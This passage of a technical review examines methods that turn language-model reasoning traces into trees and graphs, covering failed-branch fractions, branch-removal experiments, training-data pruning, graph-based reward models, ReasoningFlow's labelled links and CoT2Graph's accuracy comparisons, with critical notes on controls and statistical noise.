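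They also don't report a plain retry, in which the model attempts the same problem again without the guidance. Language models often succeed on a second attempt by chance. In the original CRUXEval experiments, Gu and colleagues found that GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting predicted the output correctly 81.9 percent of the time, which means about 145 failures in a typical pass through the 800 tasks. But it failed all ten attempts on only 54 tasks, so roughly 60 percent of the failures in a typical pass were on tasks it could solve at least once in ten tries. GPT-4 is a different and older model, but this suggests that a plain retry would recover a good part of the level 1 failures.

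Plain retries can also do well against more elaborate methods. In *Are Retrials All You Need?*, Potamitis and Arora (2025) gave several prompting methods the same budget and let each retry the problems it had got wrong. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting was more cost-efficient than Tree of Thoughts, and it solved 94 percent of their Game of 24 puzzles.

Extra guidance can make a new attempt worse. In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave language models up to six attempts at tasks on web pages and compared plain retries with three existing ways of passing on written lessons from failed attempts. None of the three beat plain retries in all six combinations of model and benchmark. On a simulated shopping site, written reflections raised the success rate of GPT-5.4 nano from 39 to 55 percent but lowered that of GLM-4.7-FlashX from 50 to 46 percent. These results may not carry over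 to the thought-tree experiment, where the guidance was general advice rather than lessons from the model's own failures on the same task. Rerunning the 20 CRUXEval traces without the guidance would have shown how many of the 16 recoveries depended on it.

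## Failed branches: counting them and cutting them out

Retrying discards the whole trace, including whatever the model got right. After finding that traces with a larger share of abandoned steps were less likely to end in a correct answer, Feng and colleagues tried removing just one abandoned line of reasoning and letting the model continue from the point before it.

### Marking what a trace abandons

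Feng and colleagues extract the graph with a single request to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Claude rewrites the trace as code for Graphviz, a program that draws graphs from a text description. Each distinct step becomes a node, which is blue if the step succeeded and pink if it was a failed attempt. A link means that the later step uses something from the earlier one, so a node can have several parents. Feng and colleagues told Claude to attach a new attempt to the step it resumes from, not to the failed attempt before it.

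This is much simpler than LCoT2Tree's five stages. Graphviz accepted every graph, which shows that the code was valid but not that the graphs were accurate. Feng and colleagues do not report comparing the graphs with human readings of the traces.

They use the graph mainly to calculate one number:

failed-step fraction = number of failed nodes / number of all nodes.

For the rectangle trace, the graph would have eight nodes, including the problem statement. The two guesses (5 and 5, and 7 and 3) are pink, so the fraction is 2/8, or 0.25. If Claude put both guesses into one node, the fraction would be 1/7, or about 0.14. A dead end several pages long also counts the same as a ten-word guess if each is a single node.

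A step counts as "failed" here if the model abandons it, whether or not it is wrong. Suppose the model tries 8 and 2, miscalculates the product as 24 and answers 8. It abandons nothing, so its failed-step fraction is 0 even though the answer is wrong. If it instead miscalculates 6 × 4 as 26 and moves on, the correct pair becomes a failed node. Feng and colleagues note that Claude may mark every step as successful even when it can identify the final answer as wrong. Some wrong steps also never affect the answer, which Lee and colleagues examine with their graphs.

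The failed-step fraction doesn't use the links between steps. A flat list of the same steps, each marked "kept" or "abandoned", would give the same number, though Claude may need some grasp of the structure to decide which steps to mark as abandoned.

### Comparing traces of the same question

Feng and colleagues tested ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three sizes of Qwen3 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-120B. They used 300 questions from HARP, a collection of US mathematics competition problems, and 198 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Each model generated 16 traces per question, or about 8,000 in all.

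For each trace, let m be the measure under test, and let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Feng and colleagues subtracted the question's averages, m̄ and c̄, then correlated m − m̄ with c − c̄ across all traces. This controls for question difficulty. They left out questions that a model always or never solved, because these give no way to compare right traces with wrong ones.

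They compared the failed-step fraction with length in characters and with the review ratio, the share of the text that checks, restates or undoes earlier work instead of moving the argument forward. Another language model, Llama 4 Maverick, labelled passages as review or progress and agreed with human labels about 90 percent of the time.

For most models, shorter traces and traces with less review were more often correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception on mathematics, where its traces with more review were more often correct. The failed-step fraction was the only measure that correlated significantly with correctness for all ten models on both sets of questions. On mathematics, the correlations were most consistent for the harder questions.

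Feng and colleagues tried 14 other graph measures that do use the links, such as the share of nodes on a path from the problem to the answer. These had markedly weaker correlations, which mostly disappeared on the science questions. The depth of the first failed step in the graph made little or no difference.

Each measure was tested separately, so it isn't clear how much the failed-step fraction adds once the length is known. Temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, may also be a confounder within each question. For nine of the ten models, the 16 traces for each question came from four temperature settings, and a higher temperature could cause both more dead ends and more wrong answers.

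### Choosing one trace out of 64

Next, Feng and colleagues sampled 64 traces for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and kept the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. This did roughly 5 to 13 percent better than picking a trace at random. If those are percentage points, that is about two to four more problems solved. Choosing the shortest trace or the one with the least review also helped most models, but by less. On GPQA-Diamond, selecting by failed-step fraction improved every model's results.

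They didn't compare this with a majority vote, which beat the GNN's single choice in the LCoT2Tree experiments.

On a further 180 hard HARP questions, the method also helped Claude, Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek-R1. But for Qwen, choosing the shortest trace or the one with the least review gave an accuracy of zero. Feng and colleagues suspect that Qwen had seen these questions in training. I don't think that explains it

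 well, since memorised answers should make short traces more accurate. A score of exactly zero looks more like a technical fault, such as empty traces coming out as the shortest.

Selecting among traces does not change them, so a measure that only reflects a problem in the reasoning would work as well as one that captures the problem's cause. Feng and colleagues nevertheless describe the selection results as causal evidence.

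### Removing a failed branch

The editing experiment is a more direct test. Claude listed the first 20 words of each step and identified where each failed branch began, so that a program could find the branch in the original text. The program then prepared three partial traces for the model to continue. If the branch in question were the guess of 7 and 3 in the rectangle trace, they would be:

- **Original:** segments 1 to 4, ending with the failed guess.
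- **Reduced:** segments 1 to 3, ending just before it.
- **Summary:** segments 1 to 3 and a short note about the failed guess.

All three partial traces leave out everything after the failed branch. The model wrote eight new continuations from each partial trace, and the score is the share that reached the correct answer. Feng and colleagues ran this test at the first and last failed branches of 80 DeepSeek-R1 traces and 160 GPT-oss-120B traces, all from HARP and with wrong final answers.

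| | Original | Reduced | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the branch raised the success rate by 8 to 14 percentage points. In three of the four rows, the summary kept at least four fifths of that gain. This suggests that the detailed working does more harm than the knowledge that an approach failed. In the fourth row, the first failed branch of GPT-oss-120B, the summary raised the success rate by only 1.5 points.

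In a single trace, unlike in some Tree of Thoughts searches, failed attempts stay in the model's input. The branches are therefore not independent, and leaving one out can change the model's chances of success on the next. The extracted graph doesn't show this influence, because Claude links the next attempt to an earlier step and not to the failed attempt.

### Whether the failed branch is to blame

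Feng and colleagues conclude that failed branches bias the reasoning that follows. However, they edited only traces that had ended in wrong answers, and that selection alone could produce a gain in accuracy.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model would succeed 50 percent of the time without a failed branch. Half of failed branches are harmful and lower this to 30 percent, and the other half raise it to 70 percent, perhaps by ruling something out. On average, failed branches make no difference. But traces with a harmful branch end wrong more often, so they make up 70 percent of the wrong traces. If the model continues those wrong traces again with the branch kept, it succeeds 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 70 = 42 percent of the time. Removing the branch raises this to 50 percent.

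That is a gain of 8 points, about the size of the two smaller gains in the table, even though failed branches do no harm on average. Sampling new continuations doesn't remove the bias, because Feng and colleagues chose the traces by how they ended. The real gains may therefore overstate the harm that failed branches do in general. Editing correct traces as well would have shown how often removing failed branches hurts.

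The reduced trace is also shorter and stops at an earlier point. Feng and colleagues did not run a control that removed a successful passage of the same length, so some of the gain could come from continuing from an earlier point, regardless of whether the removed passage had failed.

Several later experiments include parts of the missing controls. *ROM* (2026) describes a method that detects when a model is overthinking and cuts the trace there. Accuracy was 6.7 to 16.0 points higher with this method than with cutting every trace at the same fraction of its length, though both kept the same overall share of text. So where a trace is cut can matter a great deal, even when the total amount of text removed is the same. But these cuts target overthinking, not failed branches.

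The best independent support comes from Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 models a problem and one or two wrong solutions, asked them to check the solutions first, and compared their answers with ones written from scratch. On the Game of 24, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 78 percent to 43 with one wrong solution and to 25 with two. Correct solutions generally helped, so the extra text alone did not cause the drop. The models' new answers were also closer in structure to the wrong solution than answers written from scratch were. The effect was much smaller for the strongest models. With one wrong solution, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about 6 points on the mathematics sets, and sometimes none.

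This design avoids the selection problem because Cheng and colleagues did not choose cases by how the new attempt ended. But a finished wrong solution is different from a branch the model has already rejected. The nearest comparison is their analysis of cases where the model correctly judged the solution wrong. In those cases, Nvidia's Nemotron models recovered much of the loss and sometimes did better than when starting from scratch, while GPT-oss-20B still did much worse.

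*AhaPro* (2026) tested the effect of removing correct reasoning as well as wrong reasoning. Models worked on rebus puzzles, in which pictures stand for words, and the experiment deleted all their earlier reasoning but kept the evidence they had found. Two Qwen models became 31.7 and 38.6 points less likely to stick with a wrong answer, but only slightly more likely to find the right one. When the earlier answer had been correct, deleting the reasoning led to more errors. The samples were small, with 22 and 31 correct cases, but experiments that edit only wrong traces would miss these errors entirely.

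Removing a branch from the middle of a trace while keeping the rest can have almost no effect. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested this with three models playing the board game four-in-a-row. They removed the model's concluding paragraphs and one branch, then had it choose a move again. The model changed its move in 32 to 60 percent of turns when the removed branch was about its chosen move, but in at most 1.2 percent when it was the largest branch about a move it had not chosen. However, the model had written the remaining text with the removed branch in context, so any earlier influence of that branch on the text remained. The experiment rules out a large direct effect of the unchosen branch on the final choice, while Feng and colleagues were concerned with the effect on later exploration.

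Abandoning a branch may also delay the model more than it reduces accuracy. In *ARBOR*, a program checked whether each abandoned branch in Qwen3-8B's solutions to three kinds of puzzle could still have led to a correct answer. Traces that abandoned a viable branch had 1.07 times the odds of ending wrong as traces of the same length on the same task that did not. The figure was 2.90 for traces with a derivation that earlier results did not permit. After abandoning a viable branch, the model typically used about a fifth of the trace's tokens elsewhere before returning to it or finishing. These results are compatible with those for the failed-step fraction, which also counts branches that the model was right to leave, but they are a reason to distinguish those branches from viable ones.

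Together, the experiments make it likely that failed work can bias what a model writes next, especially in weaker models. They don't establish how much harm an average failed branch does.

### Pruning the traces a model learns from

Extracted graphs can also help decide what to leave out of training data. In *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) shortened long reasoning traces before using them to train small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro separated reasoning steps from connecting phrases such as "Let's simplify this", then listed the earlier steps that each step depended on, producing a directed acyclic graph.

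A program then looked for steps with exactly one parent and one child. For each of these, it measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text, over the step and its child:

score = perplexity without the step − perplexity with the step.

A low score means the text after a step is almost as predictable without it, so the program removed the lowest-scoring steps first. Zhao and colleagues varied the share of steps they removed and whether these came from the derivation, the verification or the whole trace. They then trained two small models, both already distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on the shortened traces. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks and the change in the number of tokens the trained models wrote.

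| Steps removed from the training traces | Llama-8B | Tokens | Qwen-7B | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | | 57.0% | |
| All verification | 62.9% | −5.7% | 63.0% | −9.5% |
| All derivation | 38.1% | −63.1% | 41.5% | −82.1% |
| All steps | 10.4% | −89.6% | 18.1% | −89.4% |

Removing the verification steps made both models more accurate and slightly more concise. This fits the ReJump comparison, where a small model learned DeepSeek-R1's tendency to verify and did worse on MATH-500.

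The gains are less certain than they look. Removing 50, 70 or 90 percent of the verification steps lowered Llama-8B's score to 56.5, 57.1 and 53.6 percent, respectively. On AMC 2023, a small set of competition questions, it scored 60.0 percent with 70 percent of the steps removed, 37.5 percent with 90 percent removed, and 80.0 percent with all of them removed. These swings suggest a lot of noise, and AMC 2023 accounts for more than half of Llama-8B's average gain. Qwen-7B improved more steadily.

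When Zhao and colleagues instead removed only the connecting phrases from the verification passages, average accuracy fell to about 31 percent. Both models then scored 2.5 percent on AMC 2023 but 28.3 percent on the harder AIME, so this probably reflects a fault in the answer format or the scoring.

It is also unclear how much the graph contributed. The best version removed every verification step, so the ranking by perplexity made no difference to it. A flat list with the verification steps labelled might have worked just as well, but the main results don't include that comparison.

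### A reward model trained on graph comparisons

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses graphs to train a model that scores reasoning quality. The model is meant to distinguish between traces that all reach the correct answer, since an automatic check of the answer scores them all the same.

Each trace was split at blank lines, and the pieces were merged into steps, with common opening words such as "so" and "but" marking the boundaries. DeepSeek-V3.2 then chose the parents of each step. Its options were limited to the path leading to the previous step and the end points of other branches, which kept the prompts short. A program merged each unbranched run of steps into a single node.

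DeepSeek-V3.2 then compared pairs of traces in two forms. The first was node summaries with structural markers, which showed how well each trace was organised. The second was the full text of the main path from problem to answer, which showed the quality of individual steps. For each form, the model judged efficiency and soundness, then gave an overall preference. Zhang and colleagues repeated each comparison with the traces in both orders and kept only consistent preferences, excluding ties.

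This produced 103,000 training pairs, all of them between traces with correct answers. The reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, learned to give each trace a score s such that

P(a is better than b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_a − s_b)).

Once trained, it scores the flat text of a trace, so nobody has to extract a graph to use it.

On about 1,500 new pairs, the reward model matched the graph-based preference 88.6 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.2 matched it 78.6 percent of the time when comparing the flat texts directly. Zhang and colleagues take this gap as evidence that flat text hides differences in structure, but most of it comes from 232 ties in the flat comparison, which were counted as errors. Pairs that the graph-based method tied had already been removed from the test. When the flat comparison gave a preference, it matched the graph-based one 93 percent of the time. Using graphs seems to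 have led to fewer ties and only occasionally changed which text was preferred.

The reward model also helped choose correct answers, although it was trained only on correct traces. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 44.7 percent with one trace per problem and 64.0 percent when the reward model chose the best of 16. The main comparison is with two process reward models and does not include a majority vote or a length baseline. A length baseline matters because the preferences favour efficient traces, which tend to be shorter.

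Zhang and colleagues also used the score in reinforcement learning. If v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

v × (0.8 + 0.2 × σ(s)),

where σ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. A correct answer therefore earned between 0.8 and 1, and a wrong answer earned nothing however good its reasoning looked. Across three small models, this raised average scores on science and mathematics benchmarks by 2.0 to 3.9 points compared with rewarding correct answers alone. ReasonFlux-PRM, a process reward model that doesn't use graphs, gave gains of 0.2 to 2.8 points in the same set-up.

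The graph-based reward did better in all six comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.4 points. The two reward models also differ in their training data and in what they learned to score, so the lead can't be credited to the graphs alone. A fairer test would be to train a second reward model on DeepSeek-V3.2's preferences between the same traces, shown as flat text.

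## ReasoningFlow: a graph with many kinds of relation

In the graphs of Feng and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, a step can have several parents, but the links have no labels, so a link could mean that a step uses an earlier result, checks it or doubts it. ReasoningFlow, by Lee and colleagues, gives every link one of 14 labels and divides the text into much smaller pieces.

ReasoningFlow criticizes both LCoT2Tree and ReJump for using what it calls trees of paragraphs. A reasoning model can state a value, doubt it and recalculate it within a few sentences. If one node holds all three steps, as in the LCoT2Tree version of the rectangle trace, the tree can't show them separately. The description fits ReJump less well because its nodes are partial solutions, but its extractor also merges small steps.

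### Labels for segments and links

ReasoningFlow's segments are sentences or parts of sentences. The three main types are Reasoning (deriving something new), Planning (announcing what to do next) and Reflection (commenting on earlier steps). Five more types mark special cases of reasoning: Fact, Restatement, Assumption, Example and Conclusion. Lee and colleagues give the total as eight, but their summary table and the annotation guide in the appendix both include a ninth label, Context, for text from the user, such as the problem statement.

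The 14 relations fall into four families:

| Family | Relations | What the link records |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | infer, execute, restate, elaborate-fact, exemplify | How a step follows from premises, plans or facts |
| Plan | proceed, verify, decompose, backtrack | What led the model to a new plan or assumption |
| Reflect | positive, negative, uncertain | What the model thinks of an earlier step |
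| Validate | support, attack | Whether two statements agree |

Some of these labels have similar meanings. If the model writes "that seems right" about a result, the label is "positive". If it derives the same result again independently, the label is "support", and if it only repeats the result, the label is "restate". "Backtrack" is narrower than backtracking in the usual sense, because it only connects a plan to an alternative plan. When a model drops one assumption and tries another, the label is "proceed".

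The links into a step should come from just enough earlier steps for a reader to judge whether the new step is correct. If any of those earlier steps were missing, the reader could no longer judge it.

### The rectangle trace as a DAG

Here is the rectangle trace with its seven segments kept whole. The arrows show only which earlier material each segment needs:

```
0  Problem: perimeter 20, area 24; find the longer side
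├──> 1  x+y=10 ──┐
├──> 2  xy=24 ───┼──> 3  Try 5 and 5: 25, no
│                ├──> 4  Wait, try 7 and 3: 21, no
│                └──> 5  Try 6 and 4: 24, yes
│                     ├──> 7  The longer side is 6
└─────────────────────┴──> 6  Check: 2(6+4)=20
```

Segments 3, 4 and 5 each keep their links to both equations. Segment 6 also has two parents, because it compares the pair from segment 5 with the perimeter in the problem. Segment 7 comes directly from segment 5, since the answer follows from the pair whether or not the model checks it.

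Lee and colleagues would probably divide segment 5 into an Assumption ("Try 6 and 4"), a piece of Reasoning ("24") and a Reflection ("yes"). The guess would have "proceed" links from x+y=10 and from the previous guess, and the product would have an "infer" link from the guess. "Yes" would have "positive" links from the product and from xy=24, which it compares. Unlike the drawing above, this version shows that the guess came from x+y=10 and was tested against xy=24.

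### The annotated traces

Lee and colleagues first annotated 31 traces by hand, about 2,100 segments in all. QwQ-32B-Preview had generated the traces in response to questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Two annotators labelled each trace independently, agreed closely, and used their disagreements to improve the instructions for the automatic extractor.

The extractor then processed 1,260 traces with about 247,700 segments. The traces came from five models answering 252 questions: 30 from AIME 2024, 198 from GPQA-Diamond and 24 debating topics, such as whether to prohibit flag burning. Three of the models were reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B) and two were ordinary ones (Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3).

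A small Gemini model divided the text into segments and labelled them. A larger one took each segment in turn and chose its parents and relations. It was less accurate at this than the small model was at labelling. For 289 traces the larger model's service failed repeatedly, so the small model did this step too.

### What a tree would drop

The average number of segments ranged from 29 for Qwen2.5-32B on the debating topics to 456 for QwQ-32B on AIME. The average number of incoming links per segment varied much less, from 1.3 to 2.0.

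If the average segment has d incoming links, a graph of n segments has dn links. A tree keeps at most n of them, one per segment, so it loses a share of at least

1 − 1/d.

A tree would lose about 23 percent of the links for d = 1.3 and 50 percent for d = 2.0. Lee and colleagues don't report this range, but it follows from their averages. In the rectangle drawing, seven segments have 11 incoming links, so a tree would lose four, or 36 percent.

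The real loss is probably somewhat larger, because some segments have no parents. A fact the model recalls from training, for example, may not depend on anything earlier in the trace. If one segment in ten had no parent, the range would be 31 to 55 percent, and a tree would also need made-up links to attach those segments.

Most of the lost links between Conclusions matter little. The guide requires every Conclusion to have a link from each earlier Conclusion about the same question, so a trace that states its answer five times gets ten such links. Losing the link to one of two premises is worse, because a reader who follows the tree back from the answer may never reach a mistake in that premise. If segments 1 and 2 were siblings and segment 5 were a child of segment 2, an error in x+y=10 would not be on the path to the answer.

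The loss also depends on segment length. If two premises and the step that combines them are in one segment, the graph contains no merge that a tree would leave out. Zhang and colleagues use longer steps than Lee and colleagues, and their prompt describes merging as rare.

### Similar models, local checks and expressed doubt

To compare models, Lee and colleagues counted triplets made up of two segment labels and the relation between them, such as Reasoning → verify → Planning. They compared two models' triplet distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ReJump also uses. It was 0.083 between Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, but only 0.010 between QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning models built from them. So training for reasoning seems to have made the models' distributions more alike. The type of task affected the distributions more than the model did.

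This seems to conflict with LCoT2Tree, where a GNN could often identify the model that produced a tree. But that GNN was only moderately accurate at separating models whose traces the program had split with the same cue phrases, such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Triplet counts also don't measure a graph's size or its arrangement beyond neighbouring segments, so two models could have nearly the same counts and still produce quite different graphs.

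Earlier work on verification mostly looked at checks of a complete solution. Lee and colleagues found that local checks, where the model re-examines a step soon after writing it, were about three times as common (19.1 per trace, compared with 6.1 for checks of a complete solution). When a local check led to an explicit correction, 64 percent of the original steps were correct, compared with 84 percent of the replacements. The replacements were also more likely to contribute to a correct final answer (20 percent, compared with 5 percent). But 64 percent is high for steps that the model chose to replace. Either the models often replaced steps that were correct, or the language model that judged the steps missed some of the errors.

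Steps that the models later doubted were also less likely to be correct. In the three reasoning models' traces on AIME and GPQA-Diamond, 78.1 percent of steps with a positive comment were correct, compared with 66.2 percent of those with an uncertain comment and 45.6 percent of those with a negative one. The judge assessed each step from earlier steps, so the later comment shouldn't have influenced it.

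Someone monitoring a model could use this as weak evidence, but nearly half the steps the model criticised were correct. The size of the effect also depends on the annotator. For DeepSeek-R1 on AIME, the gap between positive and negative comments was 29 percentage points with Gemini's annotations and 15 with GPT-5.1's.

The Assumption label helps with assumptions that are deliberately false. A checker that reads a step in isolation may flag it as a mistake even when it follows correctly from such an assumption. Lee and colleagues found 161 instances of proof by contradiction and 2,514 in which the model worked through mutually exclusive cases.

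### Wrong steps that don't reach the answer

Because the graph records premises, it can show whether a wrong step is connected to the final answer. On average, 79.6 percent of the wrong steps in the reasoning models' traces were not. Another 14.4 percent were connected to a wrong answer, and the remaining 6.0 percent to a correct one.

| | Wrong steps, AIME | No connection to answer | Fed a wrong answer | Wrong steps, GPQA | No connection to answer | Fed a wrong answer |
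|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 123 | 79.7% | 10.6% | 3,398 | 82.8% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 215 | 89.3% | 7.0% | 2,928 | 86.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 61 | 63.9% | 32.8% | 1,409 | 75.2% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83 | 33.7% | 62.7% | 438 | 39.0% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 405 | 28.9% | 59.5% |

The headline figures weight the six combinations of reasoning model and dataset equally, although GPT-oss-120B on AIME had only 61 wrong steps. If every wrong step counts equally, 82.8 percent had no connection to the answer and 11.2 percent were connected to a wrong answer. The ordinary models' errors were usually connected to the answer. DeepSeek-V3 on AIME is a large exception that Lee and colleagues don't explain, but their text describes its share of unconnected errors there as low.

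Some errors could look unconnected only because the extractor missed a link. Lee and colleagues checked 30 of the unconnected errors by hand and found a missing link in only three. In most of the others, the model had switched to another approach or corrected the step.

The 14.4 percent figure is less reliable. When GPT-5.1 annotated DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, the share of unconnected errors barely changed (89.7 percent), but the share that fed into a wrong answer fell from 7.0 to 1.1 percent. This share also depends on how often the model is right, since an error can't feed into a wrong answer in a trace that ends with the right one.

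Errors may still matter often. QwQ-32B made about 17 wrong steps per GPQA trace, and one can be enough to make an answer wrong. The 382 wrong steps that fed into wrong answers average nearly two per trace. A wrong step with no link to the answer may also have influenced it, as Feng and colleagues' experiments with removing failed branches suggest.

### What this means for scoring steps

Many process reward models treat the first error as decisive. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explicitly states the assumption that later steps inherit an earlier error, so every longer portion of the trace counts as wrong too. This assumption is reasonable for a short proof where each line builds on the last.

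First-error scoring works badly for traces with abandoned branches. Suppose the model in the rectangle example miscalculates 7 × 3 as 20. It rejects the pair anyway, finds 6 and 4, and answers correctly, but a first-error scorer marks everything from segment 4 onwards as wrong. With the graph, a scorer could start at segment 7 and follow the links back through segments 5, 1 and 2 without reaching segment 4. Lee and colleagues recommend using the structure to track errors like this, but they didn't test whether it improves best-of-N selection.

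Part of the problem can be solved without a graph. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) labels a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. These labels work on a flat list of steps, but they don't show which of several correct lines of reasoning the final answer came from.

Other evidence suggests that early errors can be hard to escape. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that 89 percent of reasoning errors across four models involved an early wrong commitment that shaped the rest of the trace. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' result because *Thinking Traps* examined failures on hard mathematics problems, while Lee and colleagues counted every wrong step in both successful and failed traces.

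Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the effect of errors directly. They took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small ordinary model, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. When the change was a false statement in words, the model carried it into a wrong answer in 6.5 percent of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3 percent on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU and 40.9 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In the other cases it ignored or corrected the error. On MMLU it ignored the error in 41.5 percent of cases and corrected it in 36.3 percent, but this split changed greatly with the wording of the judge's instructions.

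Wrong steps mattered more on tasks that were harder for the model. A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 carried errors forward less often. A scorer that penalises errors equally across models and tasks will probably be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others.

### In defence of trees

A tree is easier to build, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge even though they chose DAGs. The extractor has to find one parent for each segment, and a segment without one is obviously incomplete. In a DAG, the extractor has to find every parent, and nothing in the result shows that one is missing. Lee and colleagues report about $2,600 in model fees for their 1,260 traces, or roughly two dollars each. (Their totals seem to charge all tokens at the larger model's price, so the real cost was probably lower.)

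Trees are also easier to read. At 1.3 to 2.0 links per segment, an average QwQ-32B trace on AIME would have roughly 590 to 910 links. A person would struggle to follow a drawing of a graph that size, though a program can search it. A tree can be shown as an indented list with branches that the reader can collapse. Lee and colleagues accept that trees handle backtracking and verification well in tasks such as the Game of 24, where the model mostly tries one combination after another.

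They also point out that some uses need only the segment labels. They found that 24 to 51 percent of the steps that existing process reward models flagged as errors were Planning or Reflection. Such steps can't be wrong under ReasoningFlow's definitions because they don't derive anything, so a flat list of labelled segments would be enough to filter out those false alarms.

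## CoT2Graph: graph, tree and length compared on the same traces

A graph's extra links cost money to extract and make it harder to read, so it matters how much they add beyond a tree or a simple measure of length. Banfi and colleagues compared all three on the same traces. Their method, CoT2Graph, turns a finished trace into a graph and trains a graph neural network (GNN) to predict from the graph whether the answer is correct.

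The traces came from three reasoning models. DeepSeek-7B and DeepSeek-14B learned from DeepSeek-R1's output, while Xiaomi trained MiMo-7B-RL directly with reinforcement learning.

### From text to graph

A program cuts the trace at cue words such as "Wait", "So" and "Therefore", and joins any segment shorter than 100 characters to the next one, so the whole rectangle trace would become a single node. DeepSeek-7B's traces on GPQA had 62 segments on average.

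A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then compares each segment with every later one. Each request contains only the problem and the two segments. The model chooses one of six labels: inference, background information, observation, meta-reflection (planning or checking), repetition or none. It also rates the strength of the link from 0 to 10. A trace with 62 segments has 1,891 pairs, and labelling an average trace took 2.28 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

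Next, a program merges segments that repeat each other into one node, which takes over all their links. This can create loops. Consider another trace for the rectangle problem, with each short step treated as a segment:

```
1  x+y=10
2  xy=24
3  The sides are 6 and 4      uses 1 and 2
4  Recall that the area is 24
5  Check: 6+4=10              uses 1 and 3
6  So the pair fits           uses 5
7  The sides are 6 and 4      uses 6, repeats 3
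```

Every link runs forward, from step 3 to 5, 5 to 6 and 6 to 7. But once steps 3 and 7 are the same node, these links form a cycle, so the graph is no longer a DAG.

The GNN receives the links with their labels and strengths, and six numbers for each node, but none of the words. Two of the numbers give the node's position, and the other four describe how many incoming and outgoing links it has.

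Llama assesses only two segments at a time, so the graph is less likely than LCoT2Tree's tree to reflect the extractor's assessment of the final answer. The graph may still reflect an assessment of individual steps, because a strong "inference" link means Llama assessed the later segment as following from the earlier one.

### Five points between length and graph

The main comparison used 545 GPQA traces from DeepSeek-7B. The largest version of GPQA has 546 questions, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, so each trace may come from a different question. If so, no question appears in both the training and the test data. Questions could have appeared in both in the LCoT2Tree experiments, because Jiang and colleagues drew 2,000 responses per model from a version with 448 questions.

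| Predictor | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Graph size, density and link counts | 60.5 ± 4.5% |
| Logistic regression | Length alone | 65.9 ± 3.1% |
| Sequence encoder | The nodes' numbers in written order, no links | 66.1 ± 3.6% |
| GNN on LCoT2Tree | Tree | 68.2 ± 2.8% |
| Simple neural network | Node and link features, pooled | 68.4 ± 4.1% |
| GNN on CoT2Graph | Full graph | 70.5 ± 2.3% |

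The sequence encoder partly provides a control that the LCoT2Tree experiments lacked. It can use length more flexibly than logistic regression, but it did no better than length alone. So the graph's advantage probably doesn't come just from using length more flexibly.

The comparison with pooled features weakens the case for the graph more. The pooled-feature network received the same kinds of node and link features as the graph network but did not pass information along the links. It improved on length by 2.5 points, compared with 4.6 for the graph. The arrangement of the links therefore accounts for about two points at most, and the rest of the graph's gain seems to come from the kinds of nodes and links in the trace.

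None of these predictors takes the trace itself as input, so the table doesn't show whether a graph is better than flat text. Even the sequence encoder uses some graph structure, because its inputs include each node's link counts.

### Are the margins larger than the noise?

The ± figures are standard deviations over 11 random splits of the same 545 traces, each with 100 traces for testing and 445 for training and validation. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, warn that scores from overlapping training sets are correlated, so their standard deviation isn't automatically an uncertainty interval.

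The graph's spread of 2.3 points is also suspiciously small, because drawing 100 traces at random from 545 would normally make the score vary by about 4 points, even if the predictor never changed.

A rule of thumb from Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a rough idea of the real uncertainty. When two language models answer the same N questions with accuracy near p, the standard error of the difference between their scores is usually about

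√(p(1 − p) / N).

A predictor with 70 percent accuracy has a standard error of 4.6 points on a single test set of 100 traces. The 11 test sets together cover most of the 545 traces, and the standard error with all 545 would be 2.0 points. Even by that generous standard, the graph's lead over the tree (2.3 points) is barely more than one standard error. Its lead over length (4.6 points) is more than two standard errors, so it is probably real.

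Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question when both answer the same questions, since this usually reduces the noise. Banfi and colleagues could have done this because they had predictions from every method on the same traces. Without that analysis, I would treat the tree and the graph as tied on these traces.

### Removing one input at a time

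Banfi and colleagues also retrained the GNN with parts of its input removed.

| Change to the full graph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.5% |
| Hide the label "inference" | 63.0% |
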